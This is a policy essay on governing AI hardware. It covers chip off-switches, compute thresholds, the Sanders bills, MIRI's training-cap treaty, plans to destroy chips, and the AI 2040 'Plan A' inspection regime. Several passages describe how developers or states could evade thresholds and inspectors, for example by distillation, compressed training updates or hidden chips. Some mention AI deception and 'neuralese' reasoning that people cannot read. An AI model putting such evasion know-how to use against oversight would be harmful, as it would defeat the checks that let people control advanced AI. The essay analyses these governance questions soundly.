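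The more ambitious proposals would build enforcement into the chip. In one design for an off-switch, thousands of small circuits each control an essential part of the chip and stop working unless a regulator keeps renewing a digital licence. Ten thousand circuits of 40,000 transistors each would use only 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. In a milder scheme, a chip with an expired licence would slow to 1% of its normal speed. Countries that import chips would have good reason to object to either scheme, because a foreign government could use the licence against them.

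H100s already have some features useful for monitoring, namely counters that track the number of operations, a secure area for sensitive computations, and a way of checking that their basic software is genuine. But the counters are meant to help engineers find faults, not to resist cheating, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined opponent. The secure area did not yet work across many chips at once, as a large training run would require. None of these features was designed to withstand an owner who takes the chip apart.

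Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that insecure chips may need replacing before governments can rely on checks inside them. As an alternative, they describe attaching separate devices to existing chips. Some would read the data passing between chips, and others would measure electricity use to see whether it fits the work the owner has declared. These devices also need a lot of development. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need much less, though nobody knows how well they would work against a state determined to cheat.

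Ansari cites an estimate that a secure way to count operations on the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years to get enough of the new chips into use. If work had begun when Ansari wrote in April 2026, the system would be ready in late 2031 at the earliest. Governments can impose such designs because chipmaking is concentrated, which may not be true for much longer than that.

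A production quota would further slow the shift to chips with the new controls. If output grew by 2.5× a year, chips with the controls would make up about 98% of the total after four years. If output were fixed at 16.5 million a year, they would make up only 57%.

Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least ready. But this applies more to rules about how chips are used than to a production quota, which mainly requires inspectors at a small number of known factories. Ansari rates monitoring of these factories as usable now and full production controls as near-term. Even so, only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a cap on chip production.

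### Are compute thresholds the wrong target?

Much of the criticism of compute governance is about rules that apply to any model trained with more than a threshold number of operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

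Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher whom Ansari quotes, calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. The thresholds have become outdated quickly, as the computer export limits of the 1990s did. GPT-6 Astra's training run used about 94 times as much compute as the European threshold and 9 times as much as the American one.

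A threshold can also miss dangerous models below it. Ansari summarises work by Pistillo and Villalobos on how developers could get around a threshold. They could train a large model and use it to teach a smaller one that stays under the limit, improve an existing model with a little extra training, or have a model use more computation on each answer. The first method works only if the law doesn't cover models that a company keeps to itself, so lawmakers could close that gap by regulating training as well as release. The other two are harder to prevent because they take little compute or look like ordinary use.

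Some dangerous uses need hardly any compute. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. No limit on chips could stop somebody from spending $1,000 on computing. A regulator would have to act earlier, when a developer is training the model or deciding whether to publish it.

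These criticisms apply less directly to a production quota. A quota doesn't depend on anyone's definition of a model or on developers' reports of their own training runs, and it restricts chips used to run models as well as those used to train them. But this breadth also means that it slows harmless uses of AI as much as dangerous ones.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) proposes regulating frontier AI companies, including their internal models and safety practices, rather than individual models. Ball points out that many thresholds missed the first "reasoning" models, which owed much of their ability to extra training after the main run. Compute could still help to identify frontier companies, since few firms can afford to train leading models. But the scheme is voluntary and offers members protection from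 some lawsuits, so it would not slow a company willing to go without that protection.

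## Proposals to stop: construction bans, a training cap and closing the chip factories

Even a strict quota on chip production would leave AI developers with at least as much compute as they have now. People who think that is too dangerous have proposed stopping instead. Their proposals differ mainly in what they would do to hardware. Two bills in the US Congress would halt the construction of data centres and the development of the most advanced models. A draft treaty would cap the size of training runs worldwide and put most AI chips under inspection. The AI researcher David Krueger wants governments to get rid of the chips and close the factories that make them.

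### A moratorium on data centres

In March 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent U.S. senator from Vermont, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would ban building new AI data centres or upgrading existing ones and stop work on half-finished sites. The Senate sent the bill to its commerce committee.

The ban covers any site used for AI models "at scale", a term the bill does not define. It also covers any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts and either delivers at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cools its hardware with liquid. Companies could keep running their existing data centres, but the definition of a data centre includes the server racks, so replacing old chips with new ones would presumably count as an upgrade. If so, the moratorium would freeze both the number and the quality of the chips in American AI data centres.

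The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws that met a long list of conditions and expressly ended it. The laws would have to require government approval of AI products before release, ensure that workers share in the gains from AI, and prevent new data centres from raising electricity bills, harming the climate or going ahead against the wishes of local communities. Most of these conditions have little to do with whether AI is dangerous. A later Congress could also end the moratorium with an ordinary law without meeting them.

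The bill is not designed to track compute. The Energy Department would report every quarter on each data centre's water, noise, emissions, wages and cooling chemicals, among other things, but not on how many chips it has or what they are used for.

The bill's export rule could affect hardware more than its construction ban would. The rule would prohibit exports of chips for large-scale AI to any country that lacks laws like those that would end the moratorium. The United States has no such laws, and probably no other country does, so the rule would amount to a ban on nearly all exports of American AI chips. Because the Commerce Department has authority over many foreign-made chips, the ban would probably cover an Nvidia chip shipped from Taiwan to a data centre in France.

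Nvidia would therefore lose most of its customers at home and abroad. But the bill doesn't cover fabs, lithography machines or chip design, so Moore's law could continue without those sales. AI chips used only about 12% of the most advanced processor silicon in 2025, and TSMC would still have phone makers to pay for its next node. The makers of high-bandwidth memory would suffer much more than TSMC, because they sell nearly all of it for AI.

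Chinese companies would lose American chips but could keep making their own, and without American suppliers to compete with, Huawei could sell to the rest of the world as fast as it could expand. This makes the usual objection to the moratorium, that China is not slowing down, fairly strong. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good* raises this objection about AI in general, but it applies even better to chips.

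### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, introduced a second bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on other advanced AI. The bill defines superintelligence as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, used a wider definition that would also have banned AGI, because it included systems that only match people across a broad range of tasks.

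The pause would begin immediately and apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more, about half the number used to train GPT-4. It would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would have to submit their plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it. Individuals who broke the rules could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* compares the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

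Of the current American proposals, this department would come closest to the government committee that sceptics have in mind. But its sponsors describe its powers almost entirely in terms of AI systems. They mention hardware only when discussing foreign policy, where they include export controls as one way to keep superintelligence from being built abroad.

Politicians who dislike an agency usually try to cut its funding and staff, but under the rule for ending the pause, those cuts would prolong the pause. AI companies would want the department fully staffed as soon as possible, preferably with people who would write lenient rules.

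The permanent ban may be stricter than the pause. It also covers any system with one of six "precursor" traits, which include the ability to automate AI research, help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people or modify its own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) notes that the sponsors' own press release describes today's models as able to automate research and hack into computers, both listed traits. The bill prohibits even possessing such a system, so by the sponsors' own description it would outlaw the leading models now in use. If courts read the bill this way, AI companies would have far more chips than they could use, and the market for new ones would shrink much more than under the pause alone.

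Reason also objects that the bill punishes developers for what a system could do, not for harm it has done. This objection is less persuasive, because governments also regulate explosives and viruses for the harm they could do. But the bill counts any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence as a precursor. That is very broad for a law that can send people to prison, especially as its penalties cover reckless violations.

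Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, writes that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long called for an AI agency and thinks a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, may be necessary. But Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, opposes a permanent ban that only one country observes. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs better AI, hoping to attract some Republicans.

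### A treaty that caps training

If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Chinese companies would probably then advance more slowly than American ones would have, because they have only about 8% of the world's AI compute, even counting smuggled chips. If both countries paused, the paper estimates that somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. It therefore proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition of nearly every country, with the power to enforce the rules on those that stay out.

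The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. Its draft treaty would sort training runs by size:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Below 10²² | no approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | prohibited |

The treaty's upper limit on training computation is a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill. Training DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that became famous in early 2025, took about four times as much computation as the treaty would allow, and training GPT-6 Astra took over 900 times as much. People could keep using models that already exist. The paper proposes a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous.

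To enforce the cap, the coalition would find existing chips, track new ones as they left the factories, and check what the owners did with them. It would rely on intelligence agencies, customs and supply-chain records, data on power use, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, because the technology for checking them remotely is not ready. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

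Scher and colleagues argue for searching for old chips even though new ones will soon outnumber them, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. By an estimate mentioned earlier, investigators would be unable to account for around a million H100-equivalents. If those chips were all in one place and ran at 40% of their top speed, they could repeat GPT-6 Astra's training run in about four weeks. They are scattered among many owners, but a government could collect a fair number of them.

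An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would run the treaty and could change its thresholds. Having so few members would let it act quickly, but would also give two governments control over the most important technology of the time. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* takes the case for restraint seriously, but its main concern is this tendency of international agreements to concentrate power and centralise AI development. Another concern is giving up ground unwisely to authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan gives up the American lead, but think racing ahead is more dangerous.

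### What 16 chips can do

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% of their top speed (990 trillion operations a second each), they would need this long for a prohibited run:

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 5 years

Using less precise, 8-bit numbers would roughly halve the time. A small company could therefore break the cap with chips it could legally keep hidden, but doing so would take a long time. It could go faster by linking its chips to those of other small owners over the internet, although the slow connections would waste much of the chips' speed.

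The chip limit does much less to enforce the lower threshold. Sixteen H100s would reach 10²² operations in 18 days, and a single H100 would take under ten months. So the coalition would have to rely on owners to ask for approval, or find out about medium-sized runs in some other way. This gap seems tolerable, since the paper considers the large runs the dangerous ones.

The five-year figure would shrink as software improved. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, so after three years the same 16 chips could train a model as capable as today's 10²⁴-operation model in about ten weeks. The treaty would therefore also restrict research that advances towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers could track this research, since only thousands or tens of thousands of people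 have the skills for it. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only known methods, because an unfamiliar method would be a sign of secret research.

The treaty would track new chips without capping their number. But its research restrictions also cover work that would undermine verification, which could include designing better AI chips, because cheaper chips are harder to track. If the coalition interpreted the restrictions that way, the treaty would slow hardware progress directly.

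### Why a long pause has to include hardware

The researcher Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that an indefinite pause on AI would eventually have to freeze hardware progress too. The prohibited amount of computation would stay the same while its price kept falling, so more people could afford to break the rule. Governments would then have to either monitor all of them or stop hardware from improving.

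The treaty's numbers give some idea of when this would happen. Finishing a 10²⁴-operation run in one year takes about 80 H100s, which cost around $2.5 million in 2025. The table shows how long it would take before a $2,000 home computer could do the same.

| What keeps improving | Years until a $2,000 computer is enough |
| --- | --- |
| Chips at the recent rate (49% a year) and software | about 5 |
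| Chips at the recent rate | about 18 |
| Chips at the slower long-run rate (doubling every 2.5 years) | about 26 |
| Chips at half the long-run rate | about 51 |

In the first row, the home computer, using better software, would only match the ability of today's 10²⁴-operation model. The other rows assume, optimistically, that the research restrictions work perfectly. A treaty would also reduce spending on AI chips, so prices might fall more slowly.

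Barnett seems right about a pause of several decades, which is what Scher and colleagues want to be ready for. A ten-year pause could probably work without a freeze on chips if governments could hold back software. Even so, over those ten years the price of 16 H100-equivalents would fall from $500,000 to around $9,000 at the recent rate, and inspectors would have to worry about many more owners. Slowing Moore's law would help here, though it would not help much in the next few years. If a committee halved the long-run rate of improvement, governments would have about 25 more years before home computers became a problem.

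Barnett also thinks a long pause would be hard to end, because the hardware overhang would grow every year and governments that feared a sudden jump might keep extending the pause or lift it extremely slowly. A six-month pause has hardly any of these problems, but achieves little. *Pause For Thought* points out that such a short pause might slow algorithmic progress very slightly and would not slow hardware at all.

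Freezing hardware everywhere would require an authority with power over every chipmaker in every country for as long as the pause lasted. *AI pause will likely backfire* cites Barnett in arguing that the institutions needed to enforce a global pause would create an unacceptable risk of permanent global tyranny. Others reply that governments would abandon a pause long before accepting anything like that. This is plausible, but it wouldn't reassure someone who thinks only the pause can prevent human extinction.

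### Getting rid of the chips

In April 2026 Krueger proposed that governments dismantle the supply chain for AI hardware. They would destroy the chips, close the most advanced fabs and shut down much of the business of the fabs' suppliers. This goes well beyond what Barnett thinks a long pause would eventually require, and Krueger wants it done immediately. The United States and China would have to agree first, with ways of checking on each other, and other countries would probably follow.

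Krueger would have governments buy out the companies and buy back any chips they could not find, perhaps at well above the market price. Based on Epoch's figures and the growth rate used earlier, the AI chips sold from 2024 to 2026 cost roughly $650 billion. That is a little over half a percent of one year's world output, a small price for anyone who believes the chips could cause human extinction. Buying out the companies, which are worth trillions of dollars, would cost much more, unless governments first passed laws that made the companies nearly worthless.

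The buyback would have to come after the factories closed. If governments paid above the market price while the factories were still running, manufacturers could make chips just to sell to them. After the closures, hidden chips would become rarer and more valuable, especially to anyone trying to build an AI in secret, so governments would need to keep raising their price or punish owners who did not sell.

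Krueger mainly argues that removing hardware would require less surveillance than controlling software. If powerful chips are everywhere, governments can prevent dangerous uses only by watching what people do with them. Without the chips, governments might still have to monitor the people who know how to make advanced ones, in case they started again in secret, but there are few such people. Krueger also warns that governments that wait may panic after an AI disaster and even bomb data centres, and that each year of waiting leaves more chips to find.

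Critics answer that medicine, finance, science and national security depend on computing as much as AI does. They compare the plan to fighting cholera by cutting off the water supply. They add that closing a huge global industry and policing its engineers would take the kind of authoritarian state Krueger hopes to avoid.

Krueger's supporters point out that the plan targets AI chips and that most computers would keep working. Krueger thinks consumers would lose little besides AI, because phones and laptops have not improved much recently. But replacements for these devices come largely from the fabs that would close, and at least seven eighths of the lost output would be chips for purposes other than AI. Older fabs could make slower substitutes, though expanding them would take years. Scientists would have a more lasting problem, because many now run simulations on the same graphics processors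 that companies use for AI. The critics are right about the fabs, but much of their objection would not apply to a plan that scrapped only AI chips.

A narrower version would scrap AI chips and close the lines that make high-bandwidth memory and do advanced packaging. Nearly all of that output goes to AI, so the closures would barely affect hospitals and phone makers. But a country could rebuild packaging lines much faster than a leading-edge fab. The industry largely overcame its packaging shortage of late 2024 within about a year.

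Governments could also close the chip factories and let existing chips wear out, which usually takes three to six years. They would not have to confiscate any chips. But the danger might come during those years, and owners who expected no replacements would take better care of the chips they had.

### Why the treaty keeps the chips

Scher and colleagues considered decommissioning the chips and their supply chain but decided against it. Keeping the chips lets people go on using existing AI, so countries would give up less under the treaty and could accept it more easily. This matters most for the United States, whose companies own most of the chips and would lose the most if governments scrapped them.

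The price is a shorter breakout time, meaning the time that a country would need to build superintelligence after deciding to break the treaty. The more of the supply chain governments remove, the longer it takes to get ready for a large training run:

| What governments have removed | What a defector would have to do | Time before training could start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | throw out the inspectors | days or weeks |
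| AI chips | make new ones in existing fabs | months |
| AI chips, memory and packaging lines | rebuild the lines | a year or more |
| AI chips and leading-edge fabs | build new fabs | several years |
| AI chips and the whole supply chain | start almost from nothing | a decade or more |

The last row follows Scher and colleagues' estimate. The other rows are rough guesses based on how fast the industry builds things today. A country without its own chip industry would need much longer.

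Destroying only the chips would achieve little, because at the output assumed earlier for 2026, the world's factories make a million H100-equivalents every 11 days. A government that wanted a long breakout time would also have to close the factories, as Krueger proposes.

If the chips still exist, a country that breaks the treaty is delayed mostly by the training itself. China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A tenth of them could repeat GPT-6 Astra's training run in about four and a half months, though a superintelligence might need a much larger run, or several. Other countries would have to notice and respond within that time. Economic sanctions, which the coalition would try first under the treaty, usually take longer to work. A short breakout time makes the coalition more likely to have to choose between using force and letting the defector continue.

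Scher and colleagues are optimistic that good verification and a real willingness to enforce the treaty would be enough. They also assume that the models people keep using are safe to run. They write that if a model could already do much of the work of AI research, its owner could use it to find better algorithms and make up for the limit on training. Governments would then also have to control how people use existing models, which would be much more intrusive.

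That may already have happened. According to Reason, the evaluation group METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. The draft treaty dates from 2025, when it was easier to treat the chips running existing models as harmless. If those models can speed up AI research that much, inspectors would have to check how every large data centre was using the models, and the case for scrapping at least some of the chips would be stronger.

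## AI 2040: a US–China agreement on a rising limit

A treaty could also slow AI without stopping it. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a treaty in which the United States and China agree on a limit on AI capabilities and raise it together over about a decade. The story runs year by year to 2040, with more than a dozen supplements on the details. Its main branch, Plan A, is the group's recommendation to the two governments, whereas the group's earlier story, *AI 2027*, was a forecast that ended in either human extinction or a permanent concentration of power.

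In the scenario, the agreement delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Even with the delay, economic output roughly doubles every year between those years, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have paid work. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group and used to work at OpenAI, mainly wants to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves much faster than people can follow. His median forecast is that AI will be able to do all of that research by the end of 2028.

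### How the agreement would work

The two governments don't trust each other, so the agreement has to work even if each of them cheats as much as it can. The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains the mechanism in *Introducing Plan A* and in a later essay, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. It runs roughly like this:

1. Chip factories register with their government, admit inspectors from both countries and ship only to licensed customers.
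2. Those customers also register and accept inspections, and they need permission to resell a chip.
3. Owners move nearly all AI chips, old and new, into registered data centres that the other country can audit.
4. Devices in the data centres let either government halt the chips at any time. (The eventual version would be cryptographic, with cruder off-switches until it is ready.)
5. Any company that trains models there publishes basic facts such as the size of its training runs, and proves that it is running the code it claims to run.

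Companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba could then keep training models, but only up to an agreed limit, which the two governments would raise at the same time and rate. The governments would stop raising it in the mid-2030s, once AI matched the best human experts. Huge numbers of these AIs would then spend several years on alignment, the problem of making an AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. They would work inside sealed data centres, because nobody would yet know whether they were trustworthy. If they failed to solve the problem, the pause would continue.

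Companies would also have to publish their algorithms, though not their finished models. Rivals could then catch up, and the group predicts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would have at least a quarter of the leader's compute. Publication should also slow the development of new algorithms by making them less profitable. But researchers like to publish, so the rule could equally attract more of them. According to a comment under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one of the scenario's authors found this objection compelling and accepted that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulators.

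Under Plan A, each government would regulate its own companies and the other governments would check that it did, with no world regulator. A country that broke the agreement would lose its new chips. To make that possible, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would build its own in Canada. The chips in both places would stop working unless the rival government kept sending them an encrypted message allowing them to continue. The group calls this mutually assured compute destruction, after the nuclear doctrine.

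The group puts the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it at 5–20%. Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate once, according to Lawfare. He thinks there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments did adopt it, but he recommends it because he thinks every alternative is worse.

### Why the limit rises

Alexander argues against holding the limit fixed for fifty years mainly because he thinks the agreement would probably collapse before then. The START treaties on nuclear arms held for a few decades, but the last one broke down over Ukraine in 2023 and expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A longer agreement would also give a secret project more time to succeed.

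Better hardware and software also limit how long the agreement can be verified. A model that now takes a data centre the size of a city might one day need only a university's computers, and then neither government could tell whether the other was cheating. Barnett saw the same problem with an indefinite pause. Plan A tries to finish before the problem becomes serious. It has more time than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty because its ceiling is far above the treaty's 10²⁴ operations, so small owners will take longer to reach it.

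### The chips nobody finds

Alexander reports that the group estimates the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. A supplement gives an 80% range of 0.1% to 1.4% for the share of the world's AI compute that China could divert if it began a year before the agreement.

This may be less optimistic than it sounds, because rapid growth makes old hidden chips a smaller share of the total. Investigators today would probably fail to trace about a million of some 20 million H100-equivalents, or 5%. The scenario has 200 million in the world by the start of 2029, and a million would be only 0.5% of that. Scher and colleagues would answer that what matters is the absolute number of hidden chips.

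In one branch of the scenario, China hides about 500,000 H100-equivalents. Running at 40% of their top speed, these could repeat GPT-6 Astra's training run in about eight weeks. Yet the secret project doesn't reach superintelligence until around 2044. One reader asked why it would need more than ten years, when an open race would have reached superintelligence about a year after the agreement began.

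The group's answer is compute. About half of the 200 million H100-equivalents would have gone to AI research, so the secret project has only a two-hundredth as much. The group also estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the same rule works in reverse, the secret project would be slower by a factor of

5^(log₁₀ 200) ≈ 40

and a year's progress would take it 40 years. The scenario allows it much less time than that, presumably because it can copy the algorithms that everyone else has to publish.

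The estimate depends heavily on how useful those algorithms are to a small project. The group proposes that regulators steer companies towards improvements that are hard to copy or work only on a very large scale. That might help, but a regulator can't know in advance which ideas will work on small computers. The group admits to substantial uncertainty here, and its members had different intuitions.

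### Checking what the chips do

Monitoring would be cheap compared with the almost $1 trillion a year that companies already spend on AI hardware and data centres. The group expects the first round of monitoring equipment to cost less than $10 billion, and later equipment to add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

The technical problem is harder. Inspectors would have to tell whether chips that are supposed to be serving customers are secretly training a new model. One method relies on the fact that answering questions takes little communication between racks of chips, whereas training requires them to keep exchanging large updates. For a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, an update is 10¹² bytes. If inspectors removed the fast connections between racks and limited each rack to 10 megabytes a second, sending one update would take

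10¹² ÷ 10⁷ = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours

instead of less than a second. But developers can compress the updates and send them less often. By one rough calculation, with a method that developers have already used on a smaller model, the limit would slow training only about tenfold. Inspectors would ideally want a slowdown of about a thousandfold. If 0.1% of the world's chips escape monitoring altogether, slowing the monitored ones further would achieve little.

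Inspectors could also wipe each rack's memory regularly, so it couldn't build up a new model over time. In a first test by the firm Amodo Design, wiping a rack in a way an inspector could verify took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes untouched. Without the built-in storage drives, it might take 43 minutes. A third option is to rerun a random sample of the work on a computer the inspectors trust, but that computer would then handle the company's algorithms and its customers' conversations.

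Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that no such system would remove the need for trust. Each government would still have to trust the other's initial declarations, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and the people who settle disputes. It would also have to trust its rival not to use inspections for spying. Friedman adds that the project's own assessment lists core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track.

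This is a fair criticism of the timetable. Alexander thinks the technology could be ready in one to two years, but the estimates Ansari cites are that a secure way of counting operations on the chip would be ready in late 2031 at the earliest. The agreement could start without it, because Plan A begins with a temporary halt, and it is much easier for inspectors to check that a data centre is switched off than to check what it is computing. But they would need better tools by the time the halt ended.

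### Who decides what is dangerous?

Even perfect monitoring would only show the two governments what was happening. The main objection in the critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* is that Plan A has no procedure for settling disagreements about what the monitoring shows. For example, in the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators think this is fine, and American regulators want to ban it. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban in both countries.

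The critic thinks few governments would make their economy vulnerable to a rival on those terms, and asks whether the plan is "to have a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". A tiebreaking rule would be hard to add, because any rule that suited the US would tend to be unacceptable to China. The trigger for retaliation is also unclear, since radar can detect a missile launch but experts may disagree about whether an advance in AI is dangerous. And one side might destroy the other's chips for unrelated reasons, for instance because its own economy depended less on chips.

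The group replied that it had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better design, and still thinks transparency with improvised bargaining is better than the current situation. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the point about getting governments to sign. Committees that restrict technology have usually had some procedure. CoCom had a common list and could stop a member's exports, and even MITI's informal guidance began with a published forecast.

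### More chips and a faster race

Plan A would not slow hardware. In the scenario, the world's AI compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, compared with threefold in 2025, and then by 1.3 to 2 times a year until 2040. The group wants AI to advance mainly through more compute because secret projects can copy algorithms but not chips. More compute also lets companies use large models that reason in readable text, whereas smaller, cleverer models might reason in "neuralese", strings of numbers that people can't read.

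The drawback is a hardware overhang on an enormous scale. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, by the researcher Tom Davidson, compares it to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry wood. Davidson applies the group's own rule that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion five times as fast:

| If the agreement breaks down in | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed of an explosion | One that would have taken a year takes |
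| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 1× | 1× | a year |
| 2033 | 100× | 25× | two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000× | about 600× | less than a day |

A defector could also immediately use every algorithm that regulators had banned, since companies would have published them all.

Mutually assured compute destruction is supposed to prevent this, but it might not be fast enough. If the explosion takes a week, a government that needs several days to detect it and several more to debate what to do would respond too late. Davidson worries most that the government would decide not to act. If the United States broke the agreement, China could destroy the American data centres, but it would expect to lose its own in return. China would also have to destroy factories and robots, which would make up most of the physical economy in the scenario, or the United States could quickly rebuild.

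China would end up further behind if both countries lost everything built since the agreement. By 2040 it would have more than half as much compute as the United States, but the United States would have ten times as many of the older chips left in storage. Just as nuclear deterrence stops countries from attacking each other's cities, the fear of losing its own data centres would stop China from attacking American ones, which is the opposite of what Plan A needs.

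How bad this is depends on how dangerous a race would be anyway. If an intelligence explosion has a 99% chance of killing everyone, a faster one can't make things much worse. If the chance is 10%, partly because a shortage of compute would keep AI from improving too quickly, Plan A might remove the shortage that had made the race survivable. Davidson still sympathises with the plan but leans towards first banning new data centres and fabs and letting AI improve slowly through software.

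### Limiting the chips instead

A staff member at Lightcone, which worked on the scenario, argued for much the same thing in the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement. In this variant, "Plan A*", governments would heavily restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms advance, expecting the chip shortage to slow them down. Its proponent thinks that in many possible worlds this alone would gain 15 to 30 years. The plan resembles the production quota that Sastry and colleagues discuss, but is much stricter. Someone replying from the scenario's side ranked it among about five plans that can compete with Plan A, and one of the project's researchers has listed easier enforcement among its advantages.

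A rough calculation suggests that the variant would delay superintelligence by that long only if the compute shortage also slowed software progress. Suppose that AI compute grows threefold a year and that better software also reduces the compute needed for a given ability threefold a year, for a combined ninefold improvement a year. If superintelligence is three years away at that pace, it requires a 729-fold improvement. With the supply of compute frozen and software improving as before, that would take six years, a delay of only three. For a delay of 15 years, the shortage would also have to slow software progress from threefold a year to about 1.4-fold, and for 30 years, to about 1.2-fold.

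That is possible, because researchers need a lot of compute to test new algorithms. One participant in the discussion estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale or compute. But researchers would keep the compute they already have if supply were frozen, and AI now does some of their work. Only a policy that took chips away, or let them wear out without replacement, seems likely to slow software that much.

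Limits on chips look easier to enforce than limits on algorithms. Another participant imagined how regulators would handle a new algorithm. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a training method that makes its model more pleasant to use, and perhaps also smarter. The American AI agency has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because they care about a data centre that is harming fish. By the time it has discussed the matter with India, European and American companies have probably copied the method. No catastrophe has followed, so nobody wants a diplomatic fight over it. The commenter doubts that regulators could slow progress more than twofold in this way, and is much more confident that they could control chips, fabs and lithography machines, which are physical objects. BIS has fewer than 600 staff and struggles to keep track of chips, so there is little reason to think that governments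 would do better at tracking algorithms.

Kokotajlo's main worry about a world with few chips is secret projects. A hidden site with 100,000 processors would hardly matter in Plan A, because everyone else would have far more. If governments had dismantled the chip industry, the same site might slowly improve its algorithms for ten years and overtake everyone else. The commenter replied that a hidden site would run short of processors, because most fail after about five years, and that countries serious enough to destroy their own lithography machines would probably find and bomb it.

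So Plan A depends on regulators recognising dangerous algorithms year after year, and on rivals being willing to wreck their own economies if the agreement fails. The variant depends on software research needing a great deal of compute. Davidson argues for starting with the limit on chips because it is easier to reverse. If the limit proves to be a mistake, companies can build more data centres, although that takes a while, whereas reversing a build-out would require governments to persuade people to destroy data centres they already have.

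One reader raises Moore's law in a comment about Plan S, a branch of the scenario in which governments shut down AI development for much longer. Plan S apparently lets chipmakers expand and continue their research. The reader calls this a mistake, because several more decades of Moore's law would make any later race much faster, and suggests banning research on more efficient chips and reducing the capacity of fabs. This suggestion is not part of the plan, but it is the closest idea in the discussion to a committee that regulates Moore's law directly.

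### Is it a surveillance state?

When Plan A came out, several people called its chip rules an Orwellian dystopia. Alexander replied that they resemble American rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register, accept inspections and guard their stock, and pharmacies record each sale in a database. This annoys doctors and patients and sometimes contributes to shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs $14 and hardly anyone feels oppressed. There are fewer chip factories than medicine factories, and they belong to bigger companies, so they should be easier to regulate. Alexander guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to about the 95th percentile of American industries in how annoying its regulations are, and raise chip prices by perhaps a few percent.

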